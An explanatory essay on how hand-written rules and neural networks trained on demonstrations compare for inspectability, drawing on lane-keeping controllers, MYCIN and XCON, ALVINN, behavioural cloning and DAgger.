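# Teaching AI systems by demonstration instead of writing code: what learned representations gain and what they cost in inspectability

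## Two ways to give a machine knowledge

Most software follows step-by-step instructions that a person wrote. In machine learning, people instead collect recorded examples of a task done well, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose program until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. These systems can recognise faces, translate and hold conversations, skills that nobody has managed to spell out as instructions. Their knowledge is stored in a large collection of numbers that no person chose and that are much harder to read than code. *Inspectability* is the extent to which a person can find out what a system will do, and why, from its stored form.

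Keeping a car in its lane is a small enough task to do both ways.

### A written rule

> steering = −0.5 × sideways offset − 1.0 × heading error

The sideways offset is the car's distance from the lane's centre in metres, positive to the left. The heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's, in radians, positive when the nose points left. Steering is the angle of the front wheels, also positive to the left. A car 20 centimetres left of centre and pointing along the lane gets a steering angle of −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 radians, about six degrees to the right. As the nose swings right, the heading error turns negative, the second term starts to cancel the first, and the wheels straighten before the car reaches the centre.

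The two coefficients are only illustrative, but engineers do use rules of this form. *A Tutorial On Autonomous Vehicle Steering Controller Design, Simulation and Implementation* (Boyali, Mita and John, 2018) builds its steering command from the same two errors and adds a term for the road's curvature. Such a rule is *hand-written knowledge*, meaning that a person has stated what the system should do.

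The rule takes the offset and the heading error as inputs, but a camera supplies only pixels. Computing the offset from pixels requires more hand-written code, which has to find lane markings in glare or snow and locate the lane on roads without markings.

### A trained network

A *demonstration* records a situation that arose during a task and the action a competent person took in it. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA recorded about 72 hours of driving with three cameras behind the windscreen, and logged the driver's steering at the same time. They kept the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, sampled ten frames a second and paired each frame with a steering command. The two side cameras supplied off-centre views, which the team paired with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

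NVIDIA trained a *neural network*, which consists of layers of simple units, on these pairs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own *weights*, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces any negative sum with zero. If a unit receives 0.2 and 0.9 and its weights are 1.5 and −0.3, the sum is 0.03, which goes on to the next layer. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*. They change with every camera frame, while the weights stay the same. NVIDIA's network had about 250,000 weights in nine layers. It took in pixels and produced one steering number.

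*Training* is the search for good weights. The network computes a steering command for a recorded frame, the training procedure compares it with the driver's, and backpropagation calculates which way to nudge each weight to shrink the squared difference. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like a shower's temperature control, that training turns a little after each error. After training, the network steered on its own for about 98% of a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without the driver stepping in. The tests covered a few routes near the team's office, and Bojarski and colleagues call the results preliminary.

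When the network was shown a picture of an unpaved road, the activations in its first two layers traced the road's outline, but when it was shown a forest, they were mostly noise. Nobody had marked road edges in the training data. The network had formed a *learned representation*, a way of encoding information about its input in its activations.

"Representation" has more than one meaning, and the difference affects what one can hope to read in a model. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes a functional sense from a relational one. In the functional sense, a representation is a pattern of activity that helps the system do its job. The road outlines are a representation in this sense. In the relational sense, parts of a model correspond to parts of the world, as the struts of a scale-model bridge correspond to the real struts. Duede argues that researchers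 have no good grounds for believing that a network's individual units and weights match individual aspects of its subject.

The lane-keeping rule is technically a neural network too, with one unit, two weights and no activation function. Its −0.5 is readable because a person can name the quantity it multiplies. In NVIDIA's network, almost nothing between the pixels and the steering command has a name, and Bojarski and colleagues note that they cannot cleanly separate the part that finds the road from the part that steers.

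### Grown more than built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer in the study of what goes on inside neural networks, who likes to say that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei compares developing a network to growing a plant. Developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but nobody designs the mechanisms that then form. In ordinary software, by contrast, a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, contrasted AI models with an airplane, which people understand because they designed every part of it.

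Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor because it does not convey exactly what people fail to understand. Anyone with the weights can look up each one and knows the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, but lacks an explanation of how those numbers produce the behaviour, and of why training to predict words also yields abilities that nobody trained for. Duede likewise says that people can directly inspect the mathematics but not the high-level rules it carries out.

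### Where the knowledge comes from and how the machine stores it

The two lane-keepers differ in both how they got their knowledge and how they store it. A person wrote the rule as a line of text, while the network learned from drivers' demonstrations and stores what it learned as 250,000 numbers. Comparing only these two cannot show whether the loss of inspectability comes from learning by demonstration or from storing knowledge as numbers. The other two combinations, stated knowledge stored as numbers and demonstrated knowledge stored as text, also exist and help separate the two causes.

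*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a spreadsheet add-in that infers a program from examples. Given pairs such as "International Business Machines" and "IBM", it produces a short program that goes through the cell and joins the capital letters. Someone reading the program can tell without running it that "McDonald Corporation" will become "MDC". *FlashFill++*, a successor by Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, writes its programs as Excel formulas or Python.

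*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) instead compiles short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One program computes, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far have been "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x", a later layer averages the marks, and each quantity has its own labelled slot. Tracr is meant for research. Researchers know in advance how its networks work, so they can check whether an explanation of one is correct. They can't do this for a trained network, because nobody knows its true mechanism.

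| | Stored as readable text | Stored as weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stated by a person** | An expert system: if-then rules written down from a specialist's account | A program compiled into transformer weights with Tracr |
| **Shown by examples** | A spreadsheet program inferred from input-output pairs | A language model trained to predict the next word of existing text |

The spreadsheet add-in and a language model both learn from examples, but a person can read what the add-in has learned. So a system becomes opaque when it stores what it learned in weights, not simply because it learned from demonstrations.

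How hard weights are to inspect depends on how they were produced. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (November 2026) tested the finding that recent language models can write the weights of a small network directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had written a network that plays the video game Breakout with only 815 of its 20,486 weights non-zero. Two models then translated the network into Python by analysing its weights with code, without being able to run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network calculates where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks, a plan that a person could have written. A network of the same shape that had learned the game by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, most of them tiny.

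Weights learned from examples have proved harder to read. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models that had decoded the Breakout network, the full weights of small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. The model correctly found that the outputs of one classifier fell into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals. But it also mistook networks trained on photographs of fast food for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of vehicle and animal pictures. When Ahmed reordered the CIFAR-10 outputs, the model still found the groups but misidentified every class it named. These were mostly single runs, and the model had no tools, so the comparison with Breakout is loose. Still, the results suggest that weights are far easier to read when they carry an explicit plan.

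A task close to lane-keeping has now been done this way too. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) gave two language models the equations of a tractor's motion, some control theory and 25 simulated trials, and had them fill in a steering network of 253 weights that started at zero. Both wrote controllers that steered the real tractor without intervention, with errors of the same order as those of a classical hand-written rule. The networks were sparse, with a layout familiar from control engineering. The person stated the goal and the physics but left the design to the model, so how much of the knowledge a person stated is a matter of degree. The person states even less in *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), which compiles a plain-language description of a job, such as repairing malformed data files, into a compact neural program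 that runs on the user's own machine.

Writing a network's weights directly works only when there is a plan to follow. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a network of the same shape trained on examples gets 97%.

### Copying, editing and auditing the rule

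What would it take to do to a network what a person can do to one line of code? The lane-keeping rule sets the standard. Boyali and colleagues give a simplified model of a car at constant speed, in which the offset changes in proportion to the heading error, and the heading error in proportion to the steering angle divided by the wheelbase *L*, the distance between the axles. Put the rule into that model, measure progress in metres of road, write *y* for the offset and a prime for its rate of change per metre, and the result is

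> y″ + (1/L) y′ + (0.5/L) y = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring. Both coefficients are positive, so any small offset dies away. Speed does not appear in the equation. In the solution, a car with a wheelbase of 2.57 metres that starts 20 centimetres off-centre crosses the centre line and swings about 4 centimetres past it, roughly 8 metres down the road, before it settles.

*Copying* the rule means typing it into another vehicle. The copy is exact, and an engineer can copy one term without the other. Behaviour still depends on the vehicle, but predictably. The same line makes a bus with a six-metre wheelbase overshoot by about 8 centimetres, which the engineer can calculate before the bus moves.

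*Editing* it means changing a number, and the effect can be calculated in advance. The car stops overshooting the centre once the heading coefficient reaches 2√(0.5 × L), which is about 2.27 for this car, so raising the coefficient from 1.0 to 2.3 removes the overshoot.

An *audit* is an examination meant to establish whether a system does what it should and nothing it should not. The equation has already covered part of the first half, for small errors on a straight road. On a steady bend with a radius of 100 metres, the rule leaves the car about 5 centimetres towards the outside. Adding a term for the road's curvature, as Boyali and colleagues do, helps. Raising the heading coefficient would not, because the heading error on a steady bend is zero. Large errors are worse. If the wheels can turn 30 degrees, the rule applies full lock for an offset of little more than a metre at any speed,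 even on a motorway. At an offset of 6.3 metres, the heading it steers towards points back the way the car came. *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) reports the same finding for a similar linear rule and suggests capping the steering angle according to speed.

The second half of the audit, checking that the rule does nothing it should not, takes a few seconds because the rule has two inputs and no branches. Road signs and stickers cannot make it swerve, since nothing in it responds to them.

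All of this holds only where the model of the car is accurate. Boyali and colleagues' simplified model ignores the sideways slip of the tyres, which is reasonable at parking speeds but wrong on a motorway, where they use a fuller set of equations. The audit also doesn't cover the code that measures the offset.

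## Knowledge written by hand: how it works and where it stops

The lane-keeping rule is one line with two inputs. Choosing drugs for a seriously infected patient, often before the laboratory has identified the microbe, takes hundreds of rules. In the 1970s, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University wrote such a set for MYCIN, an *expert system*, which is a program that gives specialist advice by applying stored rules and facts. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's builders set three aims for such a program: it should solve problems as well as an expert, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily. MYCIN matched the experts, but it was less understandable than it looked, and adding knowledge to it was slow.

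### One rule and a chain of rules

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print MYCIN's Rule 009 both in the programming language LISP and in English. In substance it is:

> IF the organism is gram-negative AND its shape is coccus, THEN it is Neisseria (0.8)

The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, a coccus is a round bacterium, and Neisseria is a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, which is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. The people who wrote the rules chose it by judgement.

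MYCIN kept its rules separate from the code that applied them, and it mostly worked backwards from a goal. To find an organism's identity, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and tried them in turn. If a rule had a condition that was still unknown, MYCIN made settling that condition a new goal and looked for rules that could do so. It asked the doctor about conditions that no rule covered, such as the result of the gram stain.

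The doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed Rule 037, with the conditions already established (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) listed separately from the one still open. If the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule would conclude with certainty 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism.

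HOW works in the other direction, tracing a condition back to the rule or answer that established it. When the doctor typed HOW for the oxygen condition, MYCIN showed that Rule 027 had given it a certainty of 0.8. For the gram stain, MYCIN showed that the doctor had supplied the answer at question 11.

MYCIN carried certainties through the chain of rules using arithmetic that a doctor could check by hand. It multiplied the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the rule's own certainty factor. With the oxygen condition at 0.8, Rule 037 could support its conclusion at no more than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A second rule supporting the same conclusion at 0.5 would close half of the remaining gap to 1, raising the certainty from 0.64 to 0.82.

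MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands were simple to implement. The program recorded each goal and each rule it tried in a tree, and the two commands moved up and down that tree. The rule language had only 60 basic operations, each with a template, so the program could translate any rule into English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP. These explanations worked only for knowledge written as rules. The team originally wrote the last step, choosing the drugs, as ordinary LISP code, so MYCIN could not justify its drug choices the way it justified a diagnosis.

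### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose varied, difficult cases. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment based on the same written case summaries, and the team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

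| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5–62.5%) | 2 of 50 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the test is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The low percentages partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as four of the judges had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's strength partly to its being systematic, since a rare disease stays in the rules once somebody has entered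 it.

All ten cases reached MYCIN as text. Somebody had already examined the patient, looked at the slide and put the findings into words.

### Getting rules out of experts

The main difficulty was getting specialist knowledge into a program, which the team had already found to be the slowest part of building DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. This problem is called the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes the routine. An expert told an engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer made the change, reran old cases, and discussed with the expert any that now came out wrong. The expert then tried new cases until one failed, and the process started again.

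Typing a rule into MYCIN was quick. In an example from 1974, the user wrote in near-English that an organism is probably a Bacteroides if it is a gram-negative rod, lives without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut. When prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user typed 9. MYCIN split "gram negative rod" into two conditions, stain and shape, and printed the rule back for approval.

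The slow part was helping the expert find the concepts needed to state rules. The builders had also wrongly assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. Some experts needed to compare a new rule with similar ones to decide how certain its conclusion should be, and sometimes they also had to understand how the program would use the rule. The team built an editor, TEIRESIAS, to let experts correct the rules more directly, but the infectious-disease specialists never routinely used the whole editor.

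William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and looked back on it in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The team had thought its job was to move existing knowledge from the expert's head into the machine. Clancey came to think that they had been building new models of medicine with the experts, which would help explain why the work took so long.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had given a more basic reason in the 1950s and 1960s: people know more than they can tell. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person can use but cannot state. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they can't list the features they use to do it. Polanyi also pointed out that a cyclist stays up by steering into the fall, and that for a given lean, the radius of the curve must increase with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning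 it would not help a beginner ride.

So a skilled person can follow a rule without knowing it, and interviews won't bring that rule out. Engineers can sometimes get it another way. They derived the lane-keeping rule from geometry and control theory, without having to ask drivers how they steer. No such theory was available for recognizing faces. MYCIN had rules for what to conclude from a gram-negative rod, but a person at the microscope still had to recognize one in the smear.

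### When the rules pile up

The AI researcher Richard Sutton has argued that building in human knowledge loses out in the long run, even when people can state that knowledge. Companies that used expert systems had the more immediate problem of keeping the rules up to date.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, sold machines with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. Its expert system, XCON, worked out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. The lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and savings of about $25 million a year. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task.

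The first version of XCON that DEC received, in 1980, had about 750 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that after seven years it had 6,200, of which about half changed every year, or about twelve every working day. Much of this change came from new hardware. DEC estimated, according to Wright (1993), that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and a trained network would have needed new examples at the same pace. But Soloway and colleagues also found that XCON was getting harder to change, although it still performed well. DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

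Rules that are each readable can still become hard to change. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, shows one cause in MYCIN. Some of its rules have the conditions "the patient is over 17" and "the patient is an alcoholic", in that order. The age condition looks like medical knowledge, but its purpose is to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Other rules exist mainly to control when further rules run. When several rules were relevant to the same question, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had typed them in. Someone who edits a rule without knowing all this can change the program's behaviour in places that the rule doesn't mention. Large bodies of ordinary code have hidden dependencies too.

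GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests for an Australian clinical laboratory. Whenever it got a case wrong, its maintainers stored the case, edited the rules until the answer was right, and used the stored cases to test later changes. A fix often meant adding a condition to an existing rule, so over the years, short rules became long and hard to follow.

From this experience, Paul Compton and R. Jansen concluded that the clean general rule everyone was looking for does not exist. In their view, an expert who explains a conclusion makes up a justification that fits the case at hand instead of reporting how she reached it. In 1988 they proposed *ripple-down rules*, in which nobody edits an old rule. Suppose a rule predicts tennis on sunny, cool days, but on one such day that is also windy and humid, the players choose squash. The expert leaves the tennis rule alone and attaches an exception that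 predicts squash if it is windy and humid. The exception must cover the new case and none of the earlier cases that the tennis rule got right, so adding it cannot break those.

This makes upkeep much easier but reading somewhat harder. The same fact may have to appear under several exceptions, and a reader has to follow the whole path to an exception to know when it applies.

### The missing reasons

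Clancey found a different gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using the tutoring program GUIDON. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey recalls that in 1975 he knew what every word in it meant but could not see why it was correct. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this explanation, and typing WHY brought up more rules but never the reason for a rule.

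When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. Clancey's explanation is that the intermediate steps of reasoning are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor no longer goes through them. Like Polanyi's cyclist, these physicians could do more than they could explain, but they could at least state their rules.

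In MYCIN's rules about causes of disease, a certainty factor generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing drugs. A reader can see that a rule has a factor of 0.4 but can't tell how much of it reflects probability.

Clancey's earlier report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about its justification. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth can weigh that against a child's life, but the rule alone doesn't include that reason. If chemists made a tetracycline that did not settle in bone, nothing in the rule base would show that the age limit was no longer needed.

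### Does design come with an explanation?

Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* that designing something also produces an account of how it works, while search produces only the thing itself. In design, people build a piece, reorganise it into parts, and give a short, accurate account of what each part does. For example, a programmer can use a database by thinking about rows and tables without knowing where the bits are stored. In search, people specify a score, and a procedure tries out candidates and keeps the ones that score well. Training a neural network is this kind of search. It does not reward parts that a person could describe, and most possible networks are tangled, so the trained network almost certainly is too.

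Flint questions how far we can trust a trained network. Even if the network correctly sorts every list of integers in a large test, there is always a longer list that nobody has tried, so Flint would not stake lives on it without taking it apart and understanding the pieces. Similarly, the US aviation regulator looks at the manufacturer's description of each subsystem as well as the results of test flights.

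MYCIN, a designed system, only partly supports Flint's view. Each rule comes with a short, accurate description of what it does, which nobody can give for a weight in NVIDIA's steering network. But trust also requires knowing that the rule is right, and for that MYCIN's users had to rely on the doctors who supplied it and on tests like the one by Yu and colleagues. The judges in that test saw only prescriptions, so a trained network could have taken it too.

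The explanations behind rules are not always accurate either. Medical students have long learned that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey notes that research has discredited this explanation, although it still helps people remember a sound rule.

The team also built MYCIN partly by search, repeatedly adding a rule, running the cases and fixing what failed. Flint's account allows for this. It holds that programmers who build too much and reorganise too little end up with a tangle they can change only by trial and error, and XCON seems to have been heading that way. The worry is older than today's neural networks. A 2022 column in Communications of the ACM argues that large learned systems are hard to call "designed" at all, but it also recalls a 2003 lecture in which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, thinking mostly of software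 that people had written, feared that the future of computing would belong to biology instead of logic.

Writing the rules by hand does not guarantee an explanation, but it makes one much easier to recover. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by tying each to a step in the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. For the rule that links alcoholism to one type of meningitis, it printed two reasons: alcoholics are more likely to get organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and their defences are weaker. Clancey could do this because medicine already had explanations for the terms in the rules, whereas a weight in a trained network has no term to look up. By 1993 he no longer regarded such explanations as proof that a rule is correct, but valued them for helping the next person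 improve it.

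## How training on demonstrations works, and what it leaves undetermined

The person who examined slides under the microscope for MYCIN probably could not have written a rule for recognising a gram-negative rod, but could have labelled a thousand slides. Labelled slides are demonstrations. The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, training a system to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation.

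The data are pairs (s, a) of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The system is a *policy*, written π, which gives every possible action a probability π(a|s) in situation s. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise this sum over all n pairs:

> log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + … + log π(aₙ|sₙ)

A term is zero if the policy assigned probability 1 to the demonstrator's action and negative otherwise. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so training can increase the total most by improving the policy's predictions on the demonstrations it predicted worst.

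### One training step

A simple driving policy might have a single weight, w, and choose only between steering left and right. Its input x is the car's offset from the lane's centre, in tenths of a metre, positive to the left. It steers right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)).

Let w start at 0.1. In the recorded frame the car is 20 centimetres left of centre, so x = 2, and the driver steered right. The policy gives that action a probability of 0.55, and the logarithm of 0.55 is −0.60. For this formula, the slope of the log-probability with respect to w is (1 − 0.55) × 2 = 0.9, so a larger w would make the driver's action more probable. Training changes w by the slope times a step size that the engineer picks. With a step size of 0.5, w rises to 0.55, the probability of steering right rises to 0.75, and its logarithm rises to −0.29.

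That step also changed the policy's behaviour in situations nobody recorded. At 20 centimetres to the *right* of centre, the probability of steering left rose from 0.55 to 0.75 too. This generalisation is correct, but it came from the form of the policy, which treats left and right as mirror images, not from the demonstration.

Training a large network adjusts all its weights at once in the same way, using slopes computed by backpropagation. NVIDIA's squared error is a version of the same objective. If a policy's probability distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centered on one predicted steering angle, raising the log-probability of the driver's angle means shrinking the squared difference between the two angles.

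Behavioral cloning can copy a mixture of choices as faithfully as a single choice. If seven drivers in ten steered right in the same situation and three steered left, the log-likelihood of their choices is highest when the policy steers right with probability 0.7. A network that outputs only one angle cannot represent this split. At a fork in the road, the angle that minimizes its average squared error lies between the two branches, where there may be no road.

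### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a road-following network he trained at Carnegie Mellon University 27 years before NVIDIA's. Of its 1,217 inputs, 960 carried the brightness of patches in a 30-by-32 camera image, 256 came from a laser range finder, which measures the distance to obstacles, and one recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed a middle layer of 29 *hidden units*, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last gave the road's relative brightness in the current image. The training target for the steering outputs was a "hill" of activation that peaked at the correct direction and fell off on either side.

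Pomerleau believed at first that only artificial images could supply enough variety, so he wrote a program that drew 1,200 simulated roads. The program calculated the correct steering from each road's position, so a formula supplied the demonstrations in this first version. After 40 passes through the images, the network steered Carnegie Mellon's test van along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus at half a metre per second. The university's hand-written road follower drove the same course twice as fast on a more powerful computer, but its programmers had needed many months to tune it, while the network had trained in half an hour.

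A network trained on gently curved simulated roads had trouble with a sharp real bend, and a convincing simulator for multi-lane roads would have been prohibitively complex. So Pomerleau switched from simulation to training on a person's driving. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a smaller network, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, learned to drive on a given type of road from about five minutes of human driving.

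Training on live driving created two new problems. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back to it. A long straight stretch at the end of training can also make the network lose its ability to steer through bends. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but someone would have had to turn off learning during each swerve away from the centre, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

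He manufactured the missing examples instead. Software shifted each camera image sideways to show what the camera would have seen from 14 other positions. For each copy, a geometric rule supplied the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's path at a point some distance ahead. If that point lies *l* metres ahead and *d* metres to the side, the van needs an arc of radius

> r = (l² + d²) / 2d

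For a point 20 metres ahead and half a metre to the side, the radius is 400 metres. This calculation was written by hand, much like the lane-keeping rule, and it gave ALVINN nearly all of its ability to recover. NVIDIA's side cameras, with their calculated corrections, served the same purpose in 2016.

In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) tested how much the extra examples mattered. Three networks trained on 150 metres of a bicycle path that ended in a long right turn, then each drove a different 100 metres of it. All three processed the same number of images.

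| Training images | Average position | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live images only | Drove off the right side of the path | – |
| Live images and shifted copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| The same, mixed with a store of 200 recent examples | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

In a later test, Pomerleau had the van drip water along its path and measured the trail. Over 140 metres, the network kept the van an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre, compared with 5.7 for the person who had trained it. The network tended to drive slightly to the right, as its trainer did.

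### What ALVINN's hidden units responded to

In his thesis, Pomerleau settled on four hidden units because larger networks did no better. This network has just under 4,000 weights, few enough to look at. He drew the 960 weights entering each hidden unit as a picture laid out like the camera image, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones.

The network learned which features to detect without being told what to look for. After training on roads of one width, the typical hidden unit detected a whole road in one, two or three particular places. One unit responded strongly to a road on the left of the image and pushed towards a sharp left turn. Its weights were negative in the middle of the road, so it gave more importance to the road's edges than to its centre. When the training roads varied in width, a typical unit detected only the left edge of the road and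 supported a broad range of steering directions, while other units detected the right edge. On a lined highway, the units detected the painted lines.

Pomerleau could not explain why one edge detector had large weights in the far right column of the image. Another unit was clearly detecting some feature, but its picture did not show how that helped the network follow the road. He therefore showed each network roads at every position and angle and recorded how much each hidden unit pushed towards the correct output. In one network, only two of the four hidden units did so. The other two seemed to do harm until he checked the wrong outputs and found that these units were suppressing them.

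This method also revealed a fault in a network that Pomerleau trained only on straight stretches and right turns, without shifted copies. The network's weight pictures looked normal, but the sweep showed that it strongly suppressed the correct output on every road that called for a left turn. So even with four hidden units, running the network was a quicker way to find the fault than inspecting its weights.

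### How small errors compound

The bicycle-path test shows a general weakness of cloning. A policy learns from the situations the demonstrator met, but once it is in control, its own actions affect which situations come next. A slight error can take it into a situation the demonstrator never met, where it is more likely to make another error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

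Suppose a task lasts T steps, each costing 0 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly. In the demonstrator's situations, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case a single mistake leaves it lost for good, and every step from then on costs 1. A mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, and adding up over all the steps gives at most

> ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

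With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 100, which means only that the policy could fail at every step. The true worst case of this kind is about 37 lost steps out of 100, because a policy can get lost only once. The bigger problem is how quickly the loss grows with the length of the task. With the same ε, the expected loss is about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task and 2.0 in a 20-step task, nearly four times as much for twice the length.

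Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

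The policy now trains on the situations it actually reaches. If its error rate in those situations is ε, its extra cost is at most u × εT, where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to correct, u is small. For u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most one step. When mistakes can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. ε can also be larger than in plain cloning, because the policy has to do well in a wider set of situations.

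Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the policy was a weighted sum of the pixel colours. More laps by the person did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about a thousand examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

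DAgger is harder to use than it looks. Someone must label the situations that a half-trained policy gets into, and in a real car that policy has to drive while it is still learning.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The εT² bound holds the error rate ε fixed as the task length T grows. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which should lower the error rate. Counting mistakes per episode instead of per step shows by how much.

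Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and training chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is exactly the demonstrator's. Take a candidate that departs from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that n recorded episodes all fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). So with probability 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits all the recordings has

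> p ≤ ln(N/δ) / n

The bound doesn't depend on the episode length T. With a million candidates, a thousand episodes and δ = 0.05, p is at most 1.7%. Even if every departure ruined the whole episode, a 100-step task would lose at most 1.7 steps on average, and the loss would grow in proportion to T rather than T². If the loss per episode is capped, as when the only measure is whether the car arrived, the average loss doesn't grow with T.

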